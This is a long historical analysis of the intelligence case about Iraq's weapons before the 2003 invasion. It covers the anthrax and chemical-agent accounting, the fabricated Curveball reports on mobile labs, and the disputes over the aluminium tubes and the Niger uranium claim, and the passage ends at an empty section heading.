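The 26,000 litres of anthrax in the American list match a similar calculation. The Australian Parliament gives UNSCOM's minimum figures for four types of missing growth media, which add up to the 2,160 kg that the State Department cited. Only 520 kg of this was yeast extract, the type UNSCOM linked to anthrax. At 50 litres per kilogram, it would make 26,000 litres, and an error of 20 kg in the count of yeast extract would change the estimate by 1,000 litres.

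The count was much less precise than that. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media, and UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kg whose type nobody had identified. When UNMOVIC rechecked the figures, it found that the total balanced to within a few per cent, but it was still concerned about gaps for two other types, peptone and tryptone soya broth.

Iraq made its own position worse by repeatedly changing its account of its anthrax weapons. The account mattered because agent loaded into weapons had to be subtracted from the total in bulk storage. Iraq had long said that it filled 5 missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. The Iraq Inquiry records that a senior official swapped the two numbers in 1998, contradicting three years of statements by the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads. Iraq's 2002 declaration also left out about 650 kg of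 growth media imported in 1988. Hans Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that the omission appeared deliberate, because Iraq had renumbered the pages, and that the media was enough to make about 5,000 litres of anthrax. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, he also reported "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and kept some of it past the stated date of destruction. In February Iraq acknowledged the imports and said that it had counted them among its losses.

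By March UNMOVIC had built a more detailed case, which included what it called credible information that Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the Gulf War than it had declared. Its experts concluded that the extra was most likely all anthrax, and that Iraq had made it in the first two weeks of January 1991, after production had supposedly stopped. Iraq was developing aircraft spray tanks that would have needed over 24,000 litres of anthrax, but by its own account it had only about 3,400 litres left after filling its bombs and warheads. UNSCOM had also found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant at Al Daura, where Iraq denied ever making it. The annual report for 1990 showed no anthrax production there, but a senior scientist said the plant's fermenters were running in early January 1991.

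The 167 kg of yeast extract that Iraq had declared lost or stolen seemed to fit the amount its fermenters could have used. Together, the fermenters at Al Hakam and Al Daura could have produced about 7,000 litres in two weeks, which would have taken about 140 kg of the extract.

This fit is weaker corroboration than it looks. The fermenter figure is a maximum, and the same method allowed for another 7,000 litres of botulinum toxin, which UNMOVIC rejected because Iraq had too little growth media to make that much. For anthrax, the 140 kg of yeast extract was within the count's margin of uncertainty, so the count was as consistent with no extra production as with the extra production. UNMOVIC advised against asking Iraq more about yeast extract because further questions were unlikely to make the figure more precise, but in its chapter on anthrax it told Iraq to explain the missing growth media.

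UNMOVIC had information that Iraq stored about 21,000 litres of biological agent away from Al Hakam during the war, including about 10,000 litres of anthrax. Iraq said that all of it had stayed at Al Hakam and that staff destroyed it there in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought this improbable, because bringing the anthrax back would have been a serious risk while inspectors were working in Iraq and staff at Al Hakam were removing the signs of weapons work. It concluded, as a "strong presumption", that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax and that this stock "may still exist".

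The evidence gave UNMOVIC good reason to think that Iraq had not destroyed this anthrax at Al Hakam that summer, but Iraq could still have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC mentioned the possibility of a later date, but only to ask Iraq for proof.

After the invasion, American investigators confirmed much of this reconstruction. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to its final report, concludes that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax. A former researcher said that Al Hakam had kept producing until the day before the war and that the vaccine plant had made anthrax too. A programme source said that about 550 kg of peptone, which Iraq had declared lost, had gone into the undeclared anthrax. Further interviews did not support this, and the investigators found no physical evidence for it.

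The anthrax had also left Al Hakam, as UNMOVIC suspected. Rihab Taha, the head of the plant, told interrogators that her staff took it away in April 1991 and kept it in a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad, close to a presidential palace. The Washington Times (2005) reported that later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby. The Iraq Survey Group heard of other disposal sites, including a firing range where a scientist said Iraq had destroyed three tons.

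Taha's staff were afraid to tell the regime's officials what they had dumped at Radwaniyah, because the site lay among barracks of the Special Republican Guard and within sight of Saddam Hussein's palace. When Iraq admitted to its biological programme in 1995, they decided to keep the dumping secret. The Iraq Survey Group could not establish how many of their superiors knew about it, and was unsure even about General Amin, who headed the office that dealt with inspectors. Some of the officials behind the 2002 declaration may therefore have believed the false account.

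The inspectors were right that Iraq was lying about its anthrax but, as far as anyone has been able to tell, wrong to presume that a stock survived. The Iraq Survey Group saw "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, though it could not prove that Iraq had destroyed all of it. UNMOVIC later also judged that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) describes genetic tests that gave this view some support. Anthrax from Al Hakam's dump and from two excavated bombs matched the strain that Iraq had declared, although the tests could not show how much Iraq had dumped.

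### Mustard shells, VX and the missing bombs

American officials mentioned the 550 mustard shells at least six times between September 2002 and February 2003, according to *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*, a critical compilation of official statements. They had some reason for concern, because mustard gas keeps well. UNSCOM had tested shells after seven years and found the agent 94 to 97 per cent pure. But UNMOVIC estimated that the 550 shells held only a couple of tonnes. Most of the missing mustard gas, about 70 tonnes, was in the 450 bombs that Iraq said it had lost in a fire.

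Iraq gave several explanations for the 550 missing shells. One, offered by an Iraqi commission in March 2003, was that the accounts in the declaration used approximate figures. If so, the missing shells may never have existed. The Iraq Survey Group recovered a few shells with traces of mustard gas, but the fate of the 550 is still unverified. They were less than 1 per cent of the 68,000 shells that Iraq said it had filled.

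The nerve agent VX was a harder case, because Iraq had lied about it. Until 1995 Iraq admitted to making only a few grams, but it later declared 3.9 tonnes. It said it had destroyed 2.4 tonnes of spoiled VX in 1988 and dumped the other 1.5 tonnes in the summer of 1991. Soil from the dump sites contained breakdown products of VX, but the samples could not show how much Iraq had dumped, so the 1.5 tonnes remained unaccounted for.

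UNMOVIC thought that whether Iraq had learned to make a purer, more stable kind of VX mattered more than how much VX it had made, because VX made by Iraq's 1990 method lasted between one and eight weeks. UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had produced much of the stable kind before the Gulf War, but it remained suspicious for two reasons. In 1998 tests had found traces of VX breakdown products on missile warheads, although Iraq denied ever putting VX in them. In a second round of tests, two laboratories found nothing, and a third found a chemical that might have come from a nerve agent or, some experts thought, from detergent. Iraq had also offered inventories from the end of 1990 as proof that it had no VX left, but these proved very little because they did not list the 1.5 tonnes it admitted to having at the time.

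The accounts of VX's ingredients had much larger gaps. UNSCOM could not account for 1,772 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, which Iraq said had spoiled in storage. The evidence partly supported this, but UNMOVIC could not rule out that Iraq had kept some. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it made any afterwards. A former Iraqi expert told the group that Iraq could have produced significant quantities of nerve agent within two years if it imported the phosphorus compounds it needed, which suggests that it had no large usable reserve of them.

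The biggest gap came from the Air Force document that an Iraqi official had snatched from an inspector in 1998. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document recorded about 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, most of it mustard gas. The discrepancy added that amount to the total of unaccounted-for chemical agent, although nobody had found any extra bombs.

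Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 without figures from three airbases, whose records were lost when Iraq lost control of the bases in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group's general conclusion about chemical weapons makes it unlikely that the bombs survived, but does not by itself explain why the two figures differ.

### From "could have produced" to "has"

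The inspectors mostly distinguished between what Iraq could have made, what it had failed to explain and what it still had, but officials in Washington and London often did not. In September 2002 the British dossier put the matter fairly, stating that inspectors had been "unable to account for" up to 360 tonnes of chemical agent. The same month the US State Department went further, arguing that gaps in Iraq's accounts, along with its production capabilities, "strongly suggest that Iraq maintains stockpiles of chemical agents". In October the CIA repeated the argument in nearly the same words and estimated the stockpile at probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500.

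The Pentagon listed 200 tonnes of VX as unaccounted for that month, according to *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*. This was about fifty times what Iraq had declared and twice the most that international experts, meeting in 1998, thought Iraq might have been able to make before 1991.

By December the State Department was asking what Iraq was "trying to hide" by not providing information on VX, a question that assumed Iraq was hiding something. Blix had described the 6,500 bombs as a discrepancy between two sets of figures, but on 5 February Colin Powell told the Security Council that they were "missing weaponry". Powell also warned of "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax. In a passage quoted by Fox News (2015), he added, "This is evidence, not conjecture".

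Besides the gaps in Iraq's accounts, officials had intelligence reports that seemed to confirm that it had weapons, and they knew that it had hidden some before. The gaps could reasonably strengthen the case only if those reports were sound.

Officials also had to account for the decay of old chemical agents. Neither government claimed that Iraq had made chemical weapons while UNSCOM was there, so any stock had to date from before 1991 or after 1998. Iraq's sarin was on average less than 60 per cent pure when new, and within 3 to 12 months it fell below 40 per cent, Iraq's own minimum for use. An UNSCOM paper of January 1998 even said there was "no possibility of weapons remaining from the mid-1980's", although mustard gas was an exception. The British dossier addressed decay by saying that Iraq knew how to stabilise its nerve agents, which was another claim about what Iraq could have done.

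Blix himself had supplied some of the language. On 27 January he told the Council that, without evidence to the contrary, UNMOVIC "must assume" that the agent in the 6,500 bombs was unaccounted for, the Iraq Inquiry records. On 14 February, nine days after Powell's speech, he clarified what "unaccounted for" meant. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* quotes him as saying of the missing items, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He also said their existence had not been ruled out, and that Iraq had to hand them over or give credible evidence that they were gone.

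Two weeks later the State Department said that Iraq had failed to account for 1,000 tons of mustard gas, although Blix's figure also included nerve agents that would have decayed long before. UNMOVIC's experts then went beyond Blix's warning by stating a "strong presumption" about anthrax. They chose a dozen of their open questions as the main tasks for Iraq and sent the list to the Council on 19 March, the day after the inspectors left Iraq and the day the invasion began. Boese called the occasion surreal in *Unfinished Business in Iraq*.

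## Curveball and the mobile laboratories that did not exist

In its declaration, Iraq described some vehicles as refrigeration vehicles and food-testing laboratories. The U.S. State Department responded on 19 December 2002 by asking what Iraq was trying to hide about its "mobile biological weapon facilities". Iraq had no such facilities. UN inspectors who looked for them saw mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. Hans Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in a speech published on the United Nations website, that the inspectors had found no evidence of banned activity.

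The American charge depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball. His reports also changed what American agencies believed about Iraq's biological weapons in general. In the late 1990s they had judged that Iraq could have such weapons. In October 2002 their joint judgment, the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" them. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Silberman-Robb Commission's 2005 report, attributed this change largely to Curveball. President Bush had set up the commission to find out why the intelligence was wrong.

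### What Curveball claimed

CBS News later identified the engineer as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Alwan arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He then told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants.

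According to the Iraq Survey Group, Curveball said that Iraq had built seven of these mobile plants and that three had begun production. He gave six locations for them, including a railway yard in Mosul, and named the engineers he said had designed and run them. He said the programme began in 1995 to evade UN inspectors, and that Iraq disguised it as a project to build seed-purification plants. He also claimed that he was present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed 12 workers.

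Parts of Curveball's story were true. Iraq had started a seed-purification project in 1994, and many of its engineers had also worked on production lines at Al Hakam, the former anthrax plant. They had considered a mobile seed plant before choosing a fixed design. UNSCOM had found Iraqi documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". Curveball had access to both the seed project and the biological programme, so he could name real engineers and describe real buildings. Analysts who checked those details would find many of them correct, but the details did not show that Iraq had put fermenters on trucks.

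### Why American analysts could not test him

The BND questioned Curveball and passed the results to the human intelligence service of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the BND translated his words into German, and the DIA translated the German back into English. The BND would not let American officers question him, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans and did not know English.

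One American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA tried to check the story of the accident by finding out whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. The specialist noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, contrary to what the BND had said, and seemed to have a hangover.

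The American agencies also disagreed about whose job it was to check Curveball. DIA officials told the commission that their service was only a "conduit" and that a source was validated if analysts found his information credible. But analysts could judge only whether his reports were consistent, technically plausible and in line with what he could have known, and could not establish who he was, what he wanted or whether he had held the job he described.

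The CIA's weapons analysts checked Curveball's reports as best they could against satellite images and earlier intelligence, and found nothing obviously wrong. American contractors reproduced the plant he had described, and it worked. This showed that Iraq could have built such a plant, but not that it had, since a competent engineer could have invented a workable design.

### How one source came to look like four

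In December 2000 American agencies were still careful about Curveball's claims. They wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By September 2002 CIA director George Tenet was telling Senate committees that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. The National Intelligence Estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", and the table shows that there were four.

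| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What he described | What happened to his account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Seven production plants on trucks and rail | The CIA and DIA withdrew it in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | Transportable production facilities | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress | One, in early 2002 | A decision in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
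| A fourth source | One | Fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate it |

The Iraqi National Congress was an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its representatives in Washington had introduced the defector to the DIA, which questioned him in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon concluded that he was making things up, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so an analyst who opened the report had to remember the notice. Intelligence papers began using the report again in July, and the Estimate used it in October.

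The Estimate also described Curveball as an Iraqi defector "deemed credible" by the intelligence agencies. The phrase apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would have understood it to mean that the agencies trusted him. The Estimate did not mention that American officers had been unable to question him, or that the BND was having trouble managing him. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where successive short articles on the same subject seemed to confirm one another even when they were all based on one person's reports.

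### The warnings before December 2002

By early 2001 the BND was describing Curveball as "out of control" and could not find him. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of one site he had described, a seed plant at Djerf al-Nadaf, showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. CIA analysts set the problem aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible. They suggested Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

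In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said but was not convinced that he was wholly reliable. It said some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators. The CIA did not pass these concerns to analysts at other agencies.

That autumn Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, asked a BND representative over lunch whether American officers could question Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny this if anyone asked officially. Tenet wrote that the representative, when asked several years later, denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source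 whose information nobody could verify.

Even the milder version was an important warning, because the Estimate credited the same information to several sources. But Drumheller assumed that the agencies had other evidence for the mobile plants, so he gave the conversation little weight at the time.

### The week of the American verdict

The dispute inside the CIA reached a crisis in the week the United States declared Iraq in further material breach. On 18 December the agency again asked the BND for access to Curveball, saying the US government wanted to use his information publicly. The next day, the State Department published its accusation about mobile facilities, and CIA officers met to decide how far they trusted Curveball, the source of that accusation.

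Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued against relying on Curveball. She said that nobody had vetted him, that his reports had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. She added that the apparent corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. That source was probably the second asylum seeker, who later contradicted his own report.

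The assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting, and he sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the expert on the case. He also knew how much the biological case depended on Curveball, and later told the commission that without Curveball it had one other human source "but not much more". In his summary of 20 December, he played down Henoch's objections but mentioned that the BND might be losing confidence in the source.

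Also on 20 December, the BND refused access again but agreed that the Americans could use the information publicly if they protected the source. Its president also wrote to Tenet. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) describes a cable from the CIA's station in Germany that passed on his message. He said that experts from several countries had found the information plausible, but that neither they nor the BND had been able to verify it. The station did not send the letter itself, with a full translation, until 10 February 2003. Tenet testified that he never saw the letter or the cable.

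In his memoir, Tenet wrote that he "had simply been told" that the BND had cleared the use of the material. The BND had cleared it for publication, but this did not mean it believed Curveball.

### From January to Powell's speech

The warnings became more direct as Colin Powell prepared to present the American case to the Security Council. On 24 January the CIA asked its station in Germany to obtain transcripts of Curveball's interviews within three days. The station replied on 27 January that it was still trying, that nobody had been able to verify his information, and that Curveball was "problematical". It urged headquarters to think very seriously before using his claims on such an important subject.

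Drumheller told the commission that when he saw a draft of the speech, he crossed out the material from Curveball and then warned McLaughlin in person. He remembered McLaughlin replying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin did not remember this meeting, and it was not in his official calendar. But Henoch said Drumheller had told her about the conversation shortly afterwards, and James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, also remembered hearing about it from Drumheller. McLaughlin did recall asking the biological weapons analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances.

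On 4 February the specialist who had met Curveball in 2000 read the draft and emailed a CIA official to object. He mentioned Curveball's hangover and asked how thoroughly anyone had vetted him. *The Dots Never Existed*, a press article on the Senate committee's first report about the intelligence, quotes the official's reply: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

Tenet called Drumheller that night to get a phone number. Drumheller said he warned Tenet during the call that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet said that they had not discussed Curveball, and that nobody had told him of any concerns until well after the main fighting in Iraq was over.

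The written record shows that officers at several levels of the CIA doubted Curveball before the speech, but it does not settle what Drumheller told Tenet and McLaughlin in private. His memory warrants some caution. He had claimed publicly that another source, a senior Iraqi official, had told the CIA that Iraq had no active weapons programmes. Three Republican senators wrote, in additional views attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2006 report, that no document in the case supported this claim and that the CIA's records showed the opposite.

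The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, though perhaps not in detail. It found that officers' criticism became milder in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed any of the doubts to Powell, who had spent several days trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

On 5 February Powell held up a small vial of powder in the Security Council to show how little biological agent could kill thousands of people. He cited a defector whose "eye-witness account" of the mobile plants "has been corroborated by other sources". One of those sources was the man the DIA had declared a fabricator the previous May. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended meetings on 2 and 3 February to review the speech, but had not realised that the information under discussion came from that source.

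Six days after the speech, CIA officers wrote to the DIA that nobody had vetted Curveball. In response, a DIA division chief told a colleague that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that the source might be unreliable.

### The trailers

In April and May 2003 coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. An American team tested the first for anthrax and seven other biological agents, and every test was negative. The team still thought the trailer could support a limited biological process. A joint American and British unit went further and said it was probably the latest version of Iraq's mobile plants. The CIA showed photographs to Curveball, who said that some of the equipment resembled what he had described. On 28 May the CIA published a paper calling the trailers the "strongest evidence to date" of a hidden biological weapons programme.

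Analysts identified the trailers partly by using Curveball's reports, which the trailers then seemed to confirm. A CIA analyst who inspected one told the Senate committee that the conclusion was based on the joint unit's work and on the "similarity to the CURVE BALL reporting". If Curveball had invented the plants, this similarity was very weak evidence of what the trailers were for.

Engineers on a DIA-led team examined both trailers on 25 and 26 May. They concluded that the equipment could produce hydrogen gas but, as configured, could not produce biological agents. The team finished its summary on 27 May, the day before the CIA published its paper. On 6 June the CIA told Condoleezza Rice that its judgment had not changed. It said the dissenting engineers still could not find "a credible alternate use" for the trailers, although their summary had identified hydrogen production as one.

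The Iraq Survey Group later examined the trailers and found that they lacked eleven features a fermenter needs to make biological weapons. Adding ten of these would have required major changes to the equipment. The group judged that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers only to generate hydrogen.

### How the story fell apart

The Iraq Survey Group also identified nearly ninety people with possible links to the supposed programme and questioned more than sixty. None gave any evidence for it. Some were evasive, so their denials were not conclusive, but the buildings were stronger evidence against the programme.

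Investigators visited Djerf al-Nadaf six times. Curveball had said that the trailers entered a warehouse there through doors at each end. The ends were continuous sheet metal with no sign that there had ever been doors, and walls two metres high blocked the way to them. Iraq had built the walls by 1997, when, according to Curveball, one of the plants was inside. At another site, Al Ahrar, the doorways were too low for the trailers he had described.

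The search was limited because looters had destroyed one site and the staff at others were new. The evidence about Curveball himself was more damaging. His former supervisors, friends and relatives said he had lost his job in 1995, the year the mobile programme supposedly began. The engineers he had named as its designers did not know him. Relatives said he was abroad at the time of the fatal accident in 1998, and travel records later confirmed it.

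By the end of October 2003, the CIA analysts investigating Curveball had concluded that his reports were "all false". Other analysts and the agency's managers continued to defend him. According to some of the analysts, managers worried about how a reversal would look to the CIA's leadership and the rest of the government. The agency's inspector general found that managers had also wanted to wait for the Survey Group to finish and for a chance to question Curveball directly.

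When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not or would not explain the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf. Two foreign services had raised the same problem three years earlier. In May the CIA formally judged that he had fabricated his reports, and the CIA and DIA withdrew all of them. The agencies notified Congress in June.

The CIA thought that Alwan had probably lied to get permanent asylum and found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had directed him. In February 2011 he admitted to The Guardian that he had invented the story and said he had wanted to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

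### Why his word outweighed the declaration

Analysts found Curveball convincing largely because his story fitted what they already believed. Iraq had hidden its entire biological programme until 1995, so a new secret programme seemed likely. The story also explained why nobody had found one: if the plants were on wheels, inspectors could be expected to find empty buildings. In a memorandum to a senior policymaker, CIA analysts wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". They do not seem to have considered that the searches might have failed because the plants did not exist.

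Reasoning this way, analysts took details that matched Curveball's account as support and conflicting ones, such as the wall, as signs of Iraqi deception, so hardly any observation could count against him. They applied the same reasoning well beyond the mobile laboratories and came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

Officials judged the declaration in the same way. Curveball's account and Iraq's could not both be the whole truth, which was a good reason to investigate both. The inspectors could do so. On 7 March 2003 they visited the railway station in Mosul and a branch of the state seed company, according to UN News' *UN biological weapons teams carry out more inspections in Iraq* (2003). These were the kinds of places Curveball had named.

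By then the American and British governments had long since faulted the declaration for omitting the mobile plants. Iraq could have satisfied them on this point only by declaring plants it did not have.

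## The aluminium tubes and the uranium from Niger

The American charges about nuclear weapons depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy and documents about a sale of uranium, both of which experts could examine. Iraqi officials had answered both charges before handing over the declaration. The IAEA reported that, at a meeting in Baghdad on 19 November 2002, they acknowledged several failed attempts to import high-strength aluminium tubes, which they said were for 81-millimetre rockets. They also denied that Iraq had tried to import uranium after 1991. The declaration described the rocket in its missile section, but its nuclear section did not mention the tubes or any attempt to import uranium.

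On 17 December the CIA's weapons analysts criticised Iraq's nuclear account only for failing to explain the tubes and to acknowledge efforts to buy uranium from Niger. Iraq had told the truth about the tubes, and the contract with Niger was a forgery.

### What a centrifuge needs

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher share. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium gas inside a cylinder called a rotor. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes the gas through thousands of them.

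The stress on a rotor's wall rises with the square of its speed, so the material has to be very strong for its weight. The rotor also has to be wide enough for the gas to flow properly and balanced well enough not to shake apart.

In December 2000 American agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to revive its nuclear programme. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was looking for tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong and light aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples after authorities abroad seized a shipment. *Case Study* treats this as the moment when the American view of Iraq's nuclear work began to change. By October 2002 most of the agencies considered the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

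The CIA argued that the tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs. Their inner diameter was close to that of a machine described by the engineer Gernot Zippe, and their thick walls resembled those of a design by Jesse Beams that Iraq had tried before the Gulf War. The agency accepted that both designs were outdated, but thought Iraq would build what it could make without foreign help. It also pointed to the price, up to $17.50 a tube, and to Iraq's tight tolerances, which allowed only small deviations from the specified dimensions.

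A CIA contractor spun one tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, so its wall was moving at about 250 metres per second. The National Intelligence Estimate cited this test but called it only a rough indication. In January 2003 the contractors reported results that made the tubes look too weak, then issued a correction that the CIA took as proof that the tubes could survive 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department did not accept the correction.

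The department's nuclear experts agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, but thought it very unlikely that Iraq meant to. The tubes were about half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, which had a carbon-fibre rotor and separated uranium four to five times as well as a machine built from the tubes would have. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these weaker machines to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, more than any country trying to acquire nuclear weapons had ever operated.

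The walls were also more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors. Iraq would have had to machine every tube down, which made little sense if it was paying for precise dimensions. The price was not suspicious either, since an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances.

The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department. The CIA's public paper of October 2002, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, mentioned the dispute in one clause, after stating that all experts agreed the tubes "could be used" for enrichment. That was true, but the experts disagreed about how Iraq intended to use the tubes.

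### A rocket that Iraq had already declared

Iraq had been making the Nasser 81 rocket since the 1980s. It had copied the Medusa, an Italian rocket fired from aircraft, but launched its version from the ground. In 1996 it declared the rocket to the UN, and IAEA inspectors found over 66,000 tubes at the factory. They were 7075-T6 aluminium, 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001 were made of the same alloy and had the same dimensions.

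In a technical note of 13 September 2002, the Energy Department's intelligence office added evidence from how Iraq tested and finished the tubes. Iraq tested them under internal pressure, as engineers do with the casing of a solid-fuel rocket, whereas they would normally test a centrifuge rotor by spinning it. Iraq also wanted the tubes anodised (coated with a protective layer of oxide). Rocket makers do this routinely to stop parts from damaging each other at launch, but in a centrifuge the coating is unnecessary and could cause problems.

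The agencies that believed the tubes were for centrifuges relied heavily on the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, who judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. They considered the walls too thick and the tolerances too tight. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket. The Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received its reports. Rocket manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used the same alloy.

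A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa to see whether the tubes matched. The agency turned this down in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### A true explanation treated as a cover story

When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA told senior policymakers that this was probably a "cover story". It suggested in one memorandum that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the dispute between American agencies. The Army centre argued that Iraq was offering the explanation because it knew that its nuclear plans had been exposed. Both treated Iraq's true statement as further evidence for a theory of deceit that almost nothing could disprove.

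The dates alone should have raised doubts about the claim that the rockets were a cover story. Iraq had declared the rocket and its tubes five years before the purchase that the story was supposed to hide. For the claim to be true, Iraq would have had to prepare the story years in advance and manufacture tens of thousands of rockets to make it convincing.

Analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had hidden most of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and it was buying the tubes through intermediaries. But UN rules barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it would have hidden the purchases even if it wanted them only for rockets. The secrecy correctly suggested that Iraq was breaking sanctions, but it revealed little about what the tubes were for.

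The Energy Department weakened its dissent about the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, a judgment it based on other evidence, including the reports about Niger. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected that conclusion. The Energy Department's analyst later conceded to the Silberman-Robb Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict that conclusion.

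In his February speech to the Security Council, Powell acknowledged the disagreement but argued that the tubes were for centrifuges. *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons* reproduces his two main arguments, that the tolerances were far tighter than those of comparable American rockets and that successive batches had become more refined, with the latest having an anodised coating. He asked why Iraq would take such trouble over a rocket that would soon blow itself to pieces. This was a fair question about the tolerances, but the coating suggested that the tubes were for rockets.

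### The charge about Niger

The uranium claim came from a foreign intelligence service, which sent the CIA three reports in late 2001 and early 2002. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the story from the beginning, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and such a large shipment would have been hard to hide.

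In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to ask about the deal. A former prime minister said he knew of no contract with Iraq. But he described meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium sales. He said he had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. The bureau thought Wilson's report supported its doubts about a sale, while CIA analysts were more interested in the sign that Iraq might have wanted one.

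The CIA then handled the claim inconsistently. The October Estimate stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, although the claim was not among its key judgments. A few days later the CIA persuaded the White House to remove the claim from a speech by President Bush. It said that the evidence was weak and that Iraq already had 550 tonnes of uranium oxide under IAEA control. In December CIA analysts nevertheless faulted the declaration for omitting the purchase.

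The U.S. State Department published the charge on 19 December, asking why Iraq was "hiding their uranium procurement". One of its intelligence analysts had asked colleagues to write "reported efforts" instead of "efforts", but the request arrived too late. The CIA had recommended changing "Niger" to "Africa" in the American ambassador's speech that day, but nobody made the same change in the State Department's published list. In a later version, the White House accused Iraq of ignoring efforts to procure uranium "from abroad", which was even harder to check or answer.

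The American charge depended on the evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium, because if Iraq had not tried, it had no attempt to declare. Iraq could have included a denial, but resolution 1441 did not require one, and Iraq's denial to the IAEA in November had not changed the charge.

### How the IAEA exposed the forgeries

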